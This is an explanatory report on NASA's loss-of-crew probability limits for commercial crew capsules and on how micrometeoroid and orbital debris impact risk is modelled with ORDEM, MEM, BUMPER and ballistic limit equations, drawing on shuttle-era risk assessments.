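# Micrometeoroid and Orbital Debris Risk and NASA's Loss-of-Crew Targets

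## Loss-of-crew probability and the limits NASA set for station crew vehicles

Loss-of-crew (LOC) probability is the calculated chance that a space mission will kill or permanently disable at least one crew member. NASA limits this probability to 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission in the privately built capsules that carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The calculation includes rocket explosions and parachute failures, but the chance of a small particle striking the capsule in orbit affects the result most.

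NASA groups the natural and man-made objects that can hit a spacecraft as micrometeoroids and orbital debris (MMOD). Micrometeoroids are grains shed by comets and asteroids, and most are smaller than a grain of sand. Orbital debris includes dead satellites, spent rocket stages, flakes of paint and fragments from explosions and collisions. Near the station's altitude, debris hits a spacecraft at about 10 kilometres per second on average, and meteoroids at about 20. An aluminium sphere one centimetre across, moving at 10 kilometres per second, carries some 70 kilojoules, about as much as a one-tonne car at a little over 40 kilometres per hour. Radar can track objects of roughly ten centimetres or more, and the station can move out of their way. The crew depends on shielding for protection against much smaller pieces.

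### The capsules and their long stay in orbit

After the space shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had to buy seats on Russian Soyuz capsules. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts for two American replacements, worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and up to $2.6 billion to SpaceX, according to *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Boeing's CST-100 Starliner has a crew module that comes down on land and a service module that holds the engines and radiators. SpaceX's Crew Dragon has a capsule that comes down in the sea and a trunk that carries solar arrays and the fins for an emergency escape. The companies design, own and operate these vehicles and NASA buys the rides, so NASA wrote its requirements around capability and safety and left the design to the companies. A limit on the probability of loss of crew (LOC) suits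 that arrangement because it sets how safe the vehicle must be without prescribing a design.

A capsule spends nearly all of its mission docked to the station, mostly dormant and drawing station power. Under NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2015), it must be able to dock 24 hours after launch, and the trip from undocking to landing should take four to eight hours. Crews normally change over about every 180 days, but the capsule must be fit for 210. More than 99 per cent of its exposure to MMOD therefore comes while it is docked.

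The parked capsule is also the crew's lifeboat. If the station loses air, a fire makes it uninhabitable or someone falls seriously ill, the astronauts who came up in the capsule must be able to return to Earth in it within 24 hours of deciding to leave. They may also have to shelter in it for up to a day while the station recovers. Damage to the heat shield from a particle strike in the second month can therefore have no visible effect for another five months and then kill the crew on re-entry. Bergin, in *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures*, described the same pattern in the assessment for a 2009 shuttle flight, where most of the MMOD risk came from strikes on the heat shield and on exposed areas such as the radiator panels, and little from strikes on the windows.

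### What kind of number 1 in 270 is

Analysts estimate LOC probability with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which NASA's requirement documents call a probabilistic safety analysis. They list the accidents that could kill or disable someone and trace each one from its first failure through the failures that would have to follow. They then assign each sequence a probability and add up the results. For example, a debris strike might make a hole in the heat shield that nobody notices, letting hot gas enter the capsule during descent. Analysts use this method because a new vehicle has flown too few times for them to estimate the risk from its flight record.

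The loss-of-crew probability covers the period from when the crew boards before launch until it leaves the capsule after landing. It includes accidents that begin with the transport system, and NASA allows analysts to factor in the protection provided by emergency equipment, such as the system that pulls a capsule away from a failing rocket. A looser limit, 1 in 55, applies to loss of mission, which includes cases where the crew comes home early and unhurt.

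The inputs are uncertain because nobody knows exactly how many millimetre-sized fragments cross the station's orbit or how a heat shield behaves under every kind of hit. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* that analysts express the uncertainty about each basic event as a range of values and carry those ranges through the calculation. The result is a probability distribution, which shows the possible values of the LOC probability and how credible each one is. NASA's limit applies to the mean of that distribution, the average of the possible values weighted by their credibility.

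A limit on the mean risk takes pessimistic estimates into account but does not cap them. Suppose analysts consider three values equally likely: 1 in 1,000, 1 in 300 and 1 in 100. The middle value is 1 in 300, but the mean is about 1 in 209 because the 1 in 100 case raises it. A vehicle with this distribution would satisfy a limit of 1 in 200 on the mean, but there would still be one chance in three that its risk was really 1 in 100.

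NASA could have required a confidence level for LOC. Its general rules for vehicles that carry people, which NASA (2011) quoted in a presentation, call for safety criteria to hold "with a specified degree of certainty". The 2015 requirements for the capsules set a confidence level for flight control, where analysis must show a 99.73 per cent probability that the vehicle stays controllable, with 90 per cent confidence, but they set none for LOC. Dezfuli and colleagues trace the choice of the mean to a decision memorandum that the NASA Administrator received in 2011.

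The LOC figure is therefore a model estimate rather than an observed accident rate. The shuttle has both. It flew 135 times with two catastrophes, according to Fox Business' *NASA's Latest Capsules Expected to Pose Greater Risks Transporting Astronauts*, which works out to one loss in about 68 flights. Its calculated LOC probability at retirement was about 1 in 90, which SpaceNews compared with 1 in 270 for the new capsules. The observed rate averages over thirty years of flying, including early faults, while the calculated one describes the shuttle at the end of its service. On the calculated figures, the capsules have to be three times as safe per mission, even though they stay in space for months and shuttle flights lasted a couple of weeks at most.

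Flights alone could hardly confirm that a capsule meets its limit. If the true risk is 1 in 270 per mission, the chance of flying twenty missions without a loss is 93 per cent. At the shuttle's 1 in 90, it is still 80 per cent. About 800 missions without a loss would be needed to show from the record alone, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the risk was below 1 in 270. A PRA is the only practical way to apply such a limit, but it can include only the accidents that analysts have thought of and understood. Dezfuli and colleagues count both shuttle disasters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, among the accidents that arose from interactions engineers had underestimated.

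### Threshold, requirement and the contractors' share

Several limits apply to the same capsules, and press accounts do not always keep them apart.

| Limit on mean LOC | In per cent | Part of the mission | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 150 | 0.67 | Whole mission | Agency threshold, May 2011 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.50 | Whole mission, 210 days | Contractors' share, from March 2015 |
| 1 in 270 | 0.37 | Whole mission, 210 days | Programme requirement, also in the contracts |
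| 1 in 500 | 0.20 | Ascent and entry combined | Programme requirement |

The loosest of the whole-mission limits comes from a policy that covers all of NASA's human spaceflight. Dezfuli and colleagues describe a safety threshold as the greatest risk NASA will tolerate in a vehicle's first flights, and say officials use it when deciding whether to acquire the vehicle. A safety goal is a lower level of risk that NASA considers acceptable for repeated missions. NASA regards a vehicle as unsafe if its risk is above the threshold. If the risk is between the threshold and the goal, the vehicle may fly, but the programme must keep working on upgrades until the risk falls below the goal. The policy does not specify how quickly the programme must reduce the risk from the threshold to the goal.

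Besides meeting its LOC limit, a vehicle must be as safe as reasonably practicable. Engineers must therefore keep reducing risk until the next improvement would mean sacrificing money, time or performance out of all proportion to the safety gained. Dezfuli and colleagues give an ethical reason: a given level of safety, however good, is hard to defend if an easy improvement is available. A capsule can therefore meet its LOC limit and still not be adequately safe by NASA's definition.

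For station missions the threshold is 1 in 150. GAO traces it to a May 2011 memo from NASA's Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, apparently the same document as the decision memorandum that chose the mean as the measure. A breach would trigger a review of whether to terminate the Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office that manages the two contracts. Agency officials told GAO that NASA had never before used LOC as a safety threshold. The program's manager considered the metric most useful as a design tool.

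NASA carried over the stricter requirement of 1 in 270 from Constellation, a cancelled programme that had given up a goal of 1 in 1,000. The aim was "to keep an even playing field", according to minutes quoted by Bergin from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent body that advises NASA. This meant that commercial capsules were to be as safe as Constellation's would have been.

By 2015 the programme had concluded that the vehicles could not reach 1 in 270 through design alone, mainly because of MMOD, so it divided the responsibility between the contractor and NASA. In March 2015 the programme's manager signed a revision of the requirements that changed the LOC clause so that, in the words of the revision record, "it measures the design robustness to MMOD". Under the new clause the mean LOC probability may not exceed 1 in 200, and the contractor may not count the station's protective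 measures, such as inspections of the heat shield. NASA described this as a criterion for the commercial provider to manage alone, and undertook to close the remaining gap itself. The measures mentioned in the panel's minutes are inspection by robotic arm or spacewalk, changes in docking procedure, the choice of docking port and shorter stays.

A capsule that only just meets 1 in 200 has a calculated risk of 0.50 per cent, and 1 in 270 is 0.37 per cent, so NASA's measures in flight have to remove about a quarter of the vehicle's total risk. The revision relaxed the requirement for the design but not for the mission, at least as the panel understood it. According to the minutes, "there is still a 1 in 270 requirement".

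In 2018, the contracting officer told GAO that the 2014 contracts still required each company to meet an LOC limit of 1 in 270, with no credit for measures taken in flight. This was one of several inconsistencies GAO found in how officials planned to assess the figure. To interpret a claim that a capsule "met" or "missed" its LOC limit, the reader has to know which limit the claim refers to and whether inspections counted.

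### The limit for ascent and entry

NASA also wanted a separate guarantee for ascent and entry, the two most violent parts of the flight. In its first certification requirements for commercial crew vehicles, NASA (2010) promised a system about ten times as safe as the shuttle for the two phases combined, and let the whole-mission limit vary by mission type. The numerical limit that followed for ascent and entry appears in three versions: 1 in 1,000 for each phase, 1 in 500 for each phase, and 1 in 500 for both together.

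Ed Mango, who then headed the commercial crew programme, supported the second version. He told Boing Boing (2011) that the limit was 1 in 500 for ascent and "independently" 1 in 500 for entry, because he wanted to stop companies from using a very safe ascent to justify a less safe entry. These limits do not fit with the overall limit of 1 in 270 that he gave in the same interview. Two phases at 1 in 500 each add up to about 1 in 250, which exceeds the overall limit even before counting any risk in orbit. A vehicle could meet all three limits only by doing better than 1 in 500 in at least one of the phases.

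The March 2015 text, which applied while the companies built their capsules, sets a mean loss-of-crew probability of no more than 1 in 500 for "the combined ascent and entry phases". Analysts must calculate the two phases separately, but NASA checks only the sum. The figure of 1 in 1,000 for each phase comes from splitting that sum evenly, which the clause does not require. A company may therefore accept more risk in one phase in exchange for less in the other, which Mango wanted to prevent. His account may still have been right for its time, since NASA issued the first edition of the document on 8 December 2011, a day after the interview appeared, and later rewrote the clause. The revision record in NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017) lists no further change to it.

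If ascent and entry use their full allowance of 1 in 500, a mission held to 1 in 270 has about 1 in 590 left for 210 days at the station, and a contractor held to 1 in 200 has about 1 in 330. In each case, the remainder has to cover MMOD and every other danger of the orbital phase.

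## How the risk from debris impacts is calculated

Analysts calculate the MMOD risk to a capsule by estimating how many particles large enough to do fatal damage will hit it during the mission. A short formula converts this expected number, which is far below one, into a probability. The estimate needs four inputs: the particles in orbit, the area the vehicle exposes in each direction, the smallest particle that would make each part of its surface fail, and a decision about which damage would kill the crew. NASA combines them in a computer code called BUMPER, and the result goes into the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) alongside the risk estimates for engines and parachutes.

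### From expected hits to a probability

Flux is the number of particles above a given size that cross one square metre in a year. Multiplying it by the exposed area and the time in orbit gives an expected number of hits. Some surfaces can withstand larger particles than others, so analysts do this for each surface separately and add up the results:

N = Σ (F × A × T)

F is the critical flux for one surface, which counts only the particles large enough to do fatal damage there. A is the area of that surface in square metres, and T is the time in years. The probability that at least one such particle hits the vehicle is

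P = 1 − exp(−N)

The exponential comes from dividing the mission into k short intervals. The chance of a hit in each interval is N/k, so the chance of no hit in any of them is (1 − N/k)^k. As k grows, this approaches exp(−N). An expected number of one hit therefore gives a 63 per cent probability of at least one hit, since some missions would take two or three hits and others none. When N is very small, P and N are almost equal.

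Statisticians call this the Poisson model. It applies when hits are independent, meaning that one hit doesn't change the chance of another. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment and Uncertainty* (2011), part of a review of NASA's MMOD work, describes the agency's main tool as a "Poisson Consensus Model", in which analysts combine theory, measurements and assumptions into one average rate of events. The rate may vary during the mission, because the hits expected in each month are added together to get N. But analysts have to know the rate in advance, and a satellite breakup during the mission can make their figure obsolete. The formula also treats every hit as either fatal or harmless, so it leaves out the combined damage from two moderate hits on the same spot.

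Suppose a hypothetical capsule has a vulnerable area of 20 square metres, the critical flux is 0.0001 per square metre per year, and the mission lasts 210 days, or 0.575 years. N is then 0.00115, and the probability of a fatal hit is about 1 in 870. If a new measurement doubles the estimated flux, the calculated probability for the same capsule rises to about 1 in 435.

The contractor's limit can leave a risk of roughly 1 in 330 for the orbital phase. The first estimate is 38 per cent of that figure, and the second is 77 per cent.

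### The environment models, ORDEM and MEM

NASA obtains the flux of man-made debris from its Orbital Debris Engineering Model (ORDEM), which it began developing in the mid-1980s for its space station planners. The user enters an orbit and a year, and ORDEM returns the flux by size, speed, direction and material. *ORDEM 3.2*, NASA's web page for the 2022 release, lists the material classes: low-density debris (such as plastic), medium-density debris (such as aluminium), high-density debris (such as steel), intact objects, and droplets of sodium-potassium coolant.

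*ORDEM 4.0* (Matney, Vavrin and colleagues, 2025) describes how NASA estimates the number of small fragments, which nobody can count directly. For objects larger than about ten centimetres in low orbit, NASA uses the US Space Surveillance Network's catalogue. For smaller ones, it simulates the launches and known breakups since 1957 and follows the fragments forward in time. It then passes the simulated fragments through a model of a radar beam and adjusts their numbers until the model detects about as many as the real radar did. The main radar, in Massachusetts, detects debris down to about 5.5 millimetres.

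NASA estimates the amount of the smallest debris from craters on space shuttles that flew between 1995 and 2011. Particles of roughly 0.01 to 0.3 millimetres made the craters used from the windows, and particles of 0.3 to 1 millimetre made those used from the radiators. Large impacts are rare, so there is less data on larger particles. Matney and colleagues say the uncertainty is greatest near one millimetre, where the risk to spacecraft is most sensitive to the estimated amount of debris.

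Small fragments far outnumber large ones. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) reports about 100 million millimetre-sized pieces and some 50,000 objects large enough to track. The number grows about two-thousandfold as the size falls a hundredfold. A shield that stops slightly larger particles can therefore remove a considerable part of the critical flux, and a small error in estimating which particles the shield stops can change the result just as much.

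A second model, the Meteoroid Engineering Model (MEM), describes natural particles. Moorhead, Kingery and Ehlert (2019) write in *NASA's Meteoroid Engineering Model (MEM) 3* that such a model has to describe the particles' mass, direction, speed and density. MEM covers particles from a millionth of a gram to ten grams. According to NASA's *Meteoroid Engineering Model (MEM) Web Application User Guide*, lighter particles are unlikely to penetrate a spacecraft and heavier ones are too rare to add much risk. A particle at the lower limit with the density of water would be about an eighth of a millimetre across.

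MEM describes only the steady background of meteoroids, and NASA forecasts meteor showers separately. Showers add about 1 per cent to the flux at the lower mass limit and less than 10 per cent for particles smaller than about half a centimetre. Designing a capsule around an average that leaves showers out is therefore reasonable, though that average can understate the risk during a shower.

### Exposed area and direction

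An older NASA meteoroid model treated particles as arriving equally from all directions, so the orientation of a surface made no difference. Radar surveys had already shown that meteoroids come mainly from certain parts of the sky. Near Earth, the planet also blocks meteoroids from below. For a spacecraft in a circular orbit, most debris arrives in the local horizontal plane. A docked capsule keeps a nearly fixed orientation relative to its direction of travel, so some of its surfaces receive far more hits than others.

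Analysts build a digital model of the vehicle and divide its skin into small flat elements, each with an orientation and a label for the wall or shield at that point. The environment models divide the directions around the spacecraft into cells and give the flux in each cell at each speed. NASA calls this arrangement an igloo because the cells resemble blocks of snow. An element tilted by 60 degrees presents half as much area to the incoming particles as it would if it faced them squarely.

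The calculation must also use the same type of area as the flux. One of MEM's outputs is a total flux per square metre of cross-section, the area of the shadow that a sphere would cast. A sphere's surface area is four times its cross-section, so multiplying this flux by the full outer surface area of a tumbling vehicle would overstate the number of hits fourfold.

Neighbouring structures can also shield an element. On shuttle flight STS-73, BUMPER predictions led NASA to keep a cargo-bay door positioned to cover some lightly protected pressure tanks. According to the National Research Council's *Spacecraft Protection in the MMOD Environment* (2011), a fairly large piece of debris did hit the door during the mission.

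### The smallest particle that defeats a shield

Many spacecraft walls have a thinner sheet, called a bumper, mounted some distance outside them. The astronomer Fred Whipple proposed this design in the 1940s. A fast particle shatters on the bumper, and the fragments spread out as they cross the gap. They hit the wall over a wide area, so it can survive a particle that would otherwise have gone through it.

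Engineers describe the limits of such a shield with a ballistic limit equation, which gives the diameter of the smallest particle that defeats it. For particles that strike at more than about 7 kilometres per second, a standard version by the NASA shielding specialist Eric Christiansen has the form

d = K × t^(2/3) × S^(1/3) × σ^(1/3) ÷ [ρp^(1/3) × ρb^(1/9) × (V cos θ)^(2/3)]

K is a constant that depends on the units. θ is the angle between the particle's path and a line perpendicular to the surface, so V cos θ is the part of the speed directed straight into the shield. The table shows how the critical diameter d changes when one quantity doubles and the others stay the same.

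| Quantity | Symbol | Change in critical diameter if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the rear wall | t | 59 per cent larger |
| Gap between the two sheets | S | 26 per cent larger |
| Yield strength of the rear wall | σ | 26 per cent larger |
| Density of the particle | ρp | 21 per cent smaller |
| Density of the bumper | ρb | 7 per cent smaller |
| Speed into the shield | V cos θ | 37 per cent smaller |

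The formula omits the bumper's thickness because it applies only where the bumper is thick enough to break up the particle. A particle's mass is proportional to its density times the cube of its diameter, so cubing both sides shows that the equation is in effect a limit on the particle's kinetic energy, counting only its motion straight into the shield. That limit is proportional to the gap and to the square of the wall's thickness. Widening the gap adds little mass to the vehicle, but a capsule has to fit on its rocket, which restricts how wide the gap can be.

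Engineers use one formula for impacts below about 3 kilometres per second, where the particle passes through the bumper mostly intact, and another for impacts above 7. Between those speeds, they interpolate linearly between the two results. In this middle range, a faster particle can be easier to stop because it breaks up more thoroughly.

Tests with light gas guns, which fire small projectiles at targets on the ground, typically cover this range of 3 to 7 kilometres per second. Most real impacts are faster. The National Research Council notes that engineers draw the equations as a boundary between shots that went through the target and shots that did not, then use assumed exponents to extend them beyond the tested speeds. For a typical piece of debris at 10 kilometres per second, the exponent on speed in the formula above therefore comes from an assumption about energy rather than from direct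 tests.

### Which damage counts as fatal

Analysts use a ballistic limit equation to calculate whether a particle will penetrate the shield, but they must also decide what damage to each part would kill the crew. This failure criterion can affect the calculated risk as much as the shield does. For a pressurised tank, the criterion may be any hole. For a shuttle window, NASA used the depth of a pit, because a deep pit could make the pane fail during a later launch. Technicians checked the windows after every flight and replaced an average of two per mission.

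When a crater can be dangerous without puncturing the part, engineers can use a damage predictor equation, fitted statistically to test results, to calculate the size of the crater a particle makes. They choose the largest crater the part can tolerate, then solve the equation for the particle that would produce it. In a heat shield, a crater is critical if it is so deep that the remaining material could not keep out the heat of re-entry. That depth varies across the shield because some areas get hotter than others.

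De Groh, Gallo and Nahra applied this procedure to the Constellation programme's crew capsule in *Meteoroid and Orbital Debris Threats to NASA's Docking Seals*. The capsule's docking ring had a silicone rubber seal that pressed against a metal flange on the station, and particles could damage either one before docking. In the tests, spheres between 0.4 and 2 millimetres across, mostly made of aluminium, hit samples of both materials at 5 to 8.3 kilometres per second. The team then measured how much air leaked past the seal.

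The seals generally failed because a crater cut right across the rubber, a crater in the metal was as wide as the seal, or the raised rim of a metal crater stopped the rubber from closing over it. The width of a crater and the shape of its rim therefore mattered more than its depth, and the usual equations for penetration of metal plates did not apply directly. Once the team knew the smallest particle that caused a leak, it could use BUMPER to calculate how often such particles would hit.

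The docking ring had two concentric seals, so the analysis also had to combine damage to both. If each seal had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a mission, and the failures were independent, both would fail on one mission in a million. This redundancy can reduce the risk far more than a slightly thicker wall, but it doesn't apply to the heat shield, since a capsule has only one.

### How BUMPER adds up the hits

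Boeing wrote the original BUMPER code under a NASA contract in 1986, for the planned station that became the International Space Station. An updated version followed in 1991. The European and Russian space agencies have also used versions of BUMPER.

For each element of the vehicle, and each direction and speed at which particles can arrive, BUMPER calculates the critical diameter using the equation for that element's wall or shield. It takes the flux of particles at least that large from the environment model, multiplies it by the area the element presents to them and the time in orbit, and adds the result to N, the expected number of penetrations. Once N includes every element, direction and speed, the probability that no particle penetrates is exp(−N), and the probability that at least one does is 1 − exp(−N).

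Analysts calculate the expected number of penetrations separately for debris and meteoroids, because the two differ in speed and density, and then add the results. If debris contributes 0.002 penetrations and meteoroids 0.001, the total is 0.003, or about 1 in 330.

The calculation has to include the full range of impact speeds. According to NASA's guide to MEM, using only the average speed may underestimate the risk. The critical diameter shrinks as speed rises, and smaller particles are more numerous, so fast particles account for a larger share of penetrations than of impacts.

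Early versions of MEM included a ready-made flux of penetrating particles for designers' rough estimates. After a user reported a possible error in 2016, NASA found that the values were nearly ten times too small and told users to disregard them. Versions since 2013 have reported only the environment, and other codes are used to calculate penetration.

BUMPER returns a single value, whereas NASA's loss-of-crew limit applies to the mean of a probability distribution. Analysts can produce a distribution by running the code many times with varied inputs, as NASA did for the shuttle and for Orion, its capsule for flights to the Moon. The National Research Council found that the ranges of those inputs were experts' estimates supported by little data.

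### Impact, penetration and loss of crew

Most particles that hit a spacecraft do no serious harm. The shuttle Discovery came back from a flight in July 2005 with 41 impact marks, 14 of them on its crew windows. The largest was a crater less than seven millimetres wide. In August 2007 a particle penetrated one of Endeavour's radiator panels and left an exit hole 14 millimetres across. Neither flight came close to a loss of crew.

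The National Research Council separates the risk from a single impact into three terms that multiply:

P(loss) = P(hit) × P(penetration, given a hit) × P(loss, given a penetration)

BUMPER was designed to calculate the product of the first two terms. Its first users wanted to protect station modules and cautiously treated any hole in a module's wall, whatever its size, as the loss of the station or its crew. NASA later wrote a separate code, MSCSurv, to calculate the third term. It covers seven ways a penetration could be catastrophic, including a crack spreading through the wall, a lack of oxygen during escape, and escaping air making the station spin.

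For a docked capsule, the third term differs greatly between a hole in the cabin and a crater in the heat shield. A hole leaks air, and instruments can detect the change in pressure. The crew is usually elsewhere in the station and can close a hatch, so a small hole is more likely to make the capsule unusable as a lifeboat than to kill them. A crater in the heat shield leaks no air, so it triggers no pressure alarm and can stay hidden until re-entry.

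Suppose, again only for illustration, that each kind of critical damage has a 1 in 500 chance of occurring per mission. If one in ten cabin holes kills someone, holes add 1 in 5,000 to the LOC probability. If nine in ten craters do, craters add about 1 in 560. An analyst who counted only penetrations of the cabin wall would leave out the craters and miss most of the risk. The third term is also the one that inspection and rescue can change after launch.

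### The 2014 debris model

NASA's *Program Announcement* (2014), dated 20 February, announced the release of ORDEM 3.0, which replaced ORDEM2000. By then NASA had set the loss-of-crew (LOC) requirement but had not signed the capsule contracts. GAO names three changes in the new model that made LOC values harder to meet: a wider span of orbits, a greater range of debris sizes and the addition of material densities. GAO does not say how much each contributed.

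The wider span extends from low orbit to geosynchronous altitude, nearly 36,000 kilometres, where satellites orbit once per rotation of the Earth. Krisko's *The New NASA Orbital Debris Engineering Model ORDEM 3.0* gives a size range from a hundredth of a millimetre to more than a metre for orbits below that altitude. Krisko adds that the model drew on many more hours of measurements. The added altitudes should have had little direct effect on estimates for a capsule about 400 kilometres above the ground, though debris on very elongated orbits does pass through that region. New measurements can directly change the estimated flux at the station's altitude.

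Density affects the result through the ballistic limit equation. Matney (2014) points out in *ORDEM 3.0 and the Risk of High-Density Debris* that earlier models concentrated on size alone. Analysts therefore had to choose a density themselves. De Groh and colleagues, who used ORDEM2000, chose the density of aluminium, 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre, which they considered a good approximation to the average. Steel is nearly three times as dense, so by the equation above, a steel particle about 29 per cent smaller than an aluminium one can defeat the same shield.

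Steel particles can defeat the shield at a smaller size than aluminium ones, and smaller particles are more numerous, so the critical flux is higher for steel. If the number of particles grew with the inverse square of their size, slightly more steeply than NASA's two counts of debris imply, the critical flux of steel would be about twice what an analyst would get by treating the same particles as aluminium. A plastic fragment half as dense as aluminium must be 26 per cent larger to defeat the shield, which would cut its critical flux by more than a third. Sorting debris by material therefore increases the calculated risk only if there is enough steel to more than offset the plastic.

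The LOC limits did not change when the model did. A design with a comfortable margin under ORDEM2000 could therefore fail under ORDEM 3.0 without any change to the vehicle, as in the illustrative case where the flux doubled. The new model revised the estimate of the danger but did not affect the danger itself, and NASA officials later disagreed over which version should count.

### The versions in use in 2026

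MEM 3, released in 2019, is NASA's current meteoroid model, according to its user guide. In *Modeling the meteoroid environment far from the ecliptic plane*, Moorhead, Pokorný and colleagues (2025) describe version 3.1, for spacecraft traveling far above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit. They call the older version's assumption on this point perfectly reasonable for spacecraft orbiting the Earth, so the main improvement should make little difference to a station capsule.

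ORDEM 3.2, released in early 2022, still appears to be the latest version of NASA's debris model. It covers the years 2016 to 2050. NASA produced it quickly after Russia destroyed its own satellite Cosmos 1408 in a weapons test in November 2021. It adds the fragments from that test to the debris populations of ORDEM 3.1, the 2019 version, and leaves the rest of the modelled debris unchanged.

Its successor, ORDEM 4.0, was in the last stages of development in 2025. All earlier versions treated debris as spheres. Matney and colleagues describe fragments in the new model as cylinders, from long rods to flat discs. NASA took their proportions mainly from fragments of a mock satellite smashed in a laboratory. Matney and colleagues have also added a class for carbon-fibre plastic, which is common in modern satellites, and split the medium-density class in two because titanium had caused some of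 the impacts on returned shuttle surfaces.

Rods and discs can do considerably more damage to the rear wall of a Whipple shield than spheres of the same mass, so engineers will need new damage equations that account for a particle's proportions and its orientation at impact. When NASA adopts them, it will have to recalculate the risk for capsules already flying, and their LOC values may change again.

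## Why debris impacts came to dominate the estimates

MMOD dominates a loss-of-crew (LOC) estimate when it contributes more to the total than any other hazard. Its share grows if impacts become more dangerous or if engineers reduce the other risks. Suppose a vehicle has a 0.3 per cent chance of a fatal impact and a 0.9 per cent chance of some other fatal accident, so impacts make up a quarter of the total. If engineers cut the other accidents to 0.3 per cent, the total risk halves and the share from impacts rises to half, although the chance of a fatal impact is still 0.3 per cent.

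The station capsules spend months in orbit, which raises their risk from impacts, and have escape systems, which lower their risk at launch. NASA's new debris model, ORDEM 3.0, then predicted more damage to the same capsules than the previous model had.

### Long exposure, escape systems and the new model

A crew faces about the same danger during launch and landing whether it stays in orbit for a week or half a year, but the expected number of damaging impacts grows with every day in orbit. The climb to orbit takes about nine minutes, and a 210-day stay is more than 33,000 times as long. For a hypothetical capsule with a combined launch and landing risk of 0.2 per cent and an MMOD risk of 0.001 per cent per day, impacts account for about 7 per cent of the total risk on a two-week flight and just over half on a 210-day flight.

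Shuttle crews had no means of escape while the solid boosters were burning. A capsule sits on top of its rocket, and its escape engines can pull it away from a failing rocket. If a rocket fails on one launch in 100 and the escape system saves the crew nine times out of ten, launch failures add only 1 in 1,000 to the LOC probability. The escape system can't help a crew whose heat shield has been damaged by debris, so the better it works, the larger MMOD's share of the total LOC probability becomes.

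A 1995 assessment put the shuttle's median risk at 1 in 248 for ascent and 1 in 350 for re-entry, or 1 in 145 combined. NASA's limit for the new capsules is 1 in 500 for both phases combined, less than a third of the shuttle's risk. That limit also covers parachutes, heat shields and anything else that can fail during ascent or re-entry, so it is hard to isolate the contribution of escape systems.

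One change in ORDEM 3.0 was to treat dense fragments separately. Christiansen's July 2014 briefing, *Micrometeoroid and Orbital Debris (MMOD) Risk Overview*, listed steel debris as a major issue. It rated the MMOD risk as high for the heat shields of vehicles that bring station crews home, both Soyuz and the commercial capsules.

But the problem began before the new model existed. Impacts had ranked among the shuttle's worst hazards since the 1990s, and the designers of Constellation, NASA's cancelled successor to the shuttle, had faced the problem too.

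### The shuttle estimates

On the third day of his first shuttle flight, in 1983, the astronaut Frederick Hauck noticed a small pit in a cabin window. Residue in the pit contained titanium and aluminium, which suggested that a flake of paint from a spacecraft or rocket had made it. Hauck later chaired the National Research Council committee that reviewed the shuttle's MMOD risk, and he describes the pit in the preface to its report (1997).

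The 1995 assessment left out MMOD. The following May, the shuttle programme's manager told mission planners to aim for a probability of critical penetration no higher than 1 in 200 per flight. *Risk Management Strategy*, a chapter of the same National Academies review, notes that 1 in 200 equalled the worst prediction for any single mission up to then. In effect, NASA had set the limit at a risk it had already accepted.

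Adding the full 1 in 200 to the assessment's median raises the total from 1 in 145 to 1 in 84:

0.40% (ascent) + 0.29% (re-entry) + 0.50% (MMOD) = 1.19%

The committee wrote that MMOD nearly doubled the overall risk on some missions. When MMOD risk is at the limit, it increases the overall risk by 73 per cent and makes up 42 per cent of the new total, slightly more than ascent. NASA set a second limit of 1 in 60 for MMOD damage that would force a mission to end early. The next most likely cause of an early end, a leak of hydrazine fuel, had a probability of about 1 in 1,300.

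The committee accepted that the predictions might be too high. Until 1995, analysts had treated any penetration of the wings as fatal, but later studies showed that the shuttle could survive some of them. If the true risk were 1 in 400, MMOD would account for about 27 per cent of the total and drop from first place to third, behind ascent and re-entry. The committee complained that NASA had put far less effort into understanding and reducing this risk than comparable ones, such as an explosion of the main engines. It recommended a stricter limit and a new assessment that included impacts.

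The news article *Debris is Shuttle's Biggest Threat* (Kelly, 2005) reported early results of such an assessment. In those results, debris strikes accounted for 11 of the 20 most likely ways to lose a shuttle and its crew, and for about half of the total risk. The two most likely were hits on the wing flaps that steer the shuttle during descent. NASA declined to comment because the study was unfinished.

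The count of 11 is weaker evidence than the estimate of half because it depends on how analysts divide the scenarios. Listing hits on the flaps, the wing edge and the heat-shield tiles separately produces more debris entries than listing all impacts as one, without changing the total risk. In the edition that NASA presented in 2006, the share of risk from micrometeoroid and orbital debris impacts was down from half to about 21 per cent, at 1 in 320 out of a total of 1 in 67. They ranked second to strikes by foam and other material during ascent, the kind that destroyed Columbia in 2003, at 1 in 250.

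Hamlin, Canga and colleagues describe the next edition in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*. The estimated risk from impacts rose only slightly, from 1 in 320 to 1 in 277, but it was now the largest item, at 31 per cent of a total risk of 1 in 85. The estimate for ascent debris had fallen by about 70 per cent, to 1 in 840, because NASA had reduced foam loss and introduced inspection, repair and rescue in orbit. If the impact risk had stayed at 1 in 320, its share of the total would still have risen from 21 to about 28 per cent, so about two thirds of the increase in share came from the fall in other risks.

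The impact estimate changed little because two large changes mostly offset each other. After Columbia, NASA re-examined how much damage the wing's leading edge could take, and the new criteria would have roughly doubled the calculated MMOD risk. Credit for inspection, repair and rescue cancelled most of that increase. Hamlin and colleagues also distinguished when an accident begins from when it kills the crew. Accidents that began in orbit made up about 45 per cent of the total risk, but losses that occurred in orbit made up only 17 per cent. Losses during entry made up more than half.

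The risk from debris differed widely between missions. In May 2009, the shuttle Atlantis was due to fly mission STS-125 to the Hubble Space Telescope, about 560 kilometres up. Three months earlier, a dead Russian satellite had collided with an Iridium communications satellite. The preliminary estimate of the risk of a catastrophic impact on STS-125 was 1 in 185. Bergin reports an error factor of 1.35, which gives a range of roughly 1 in 137 to 1 in 250.

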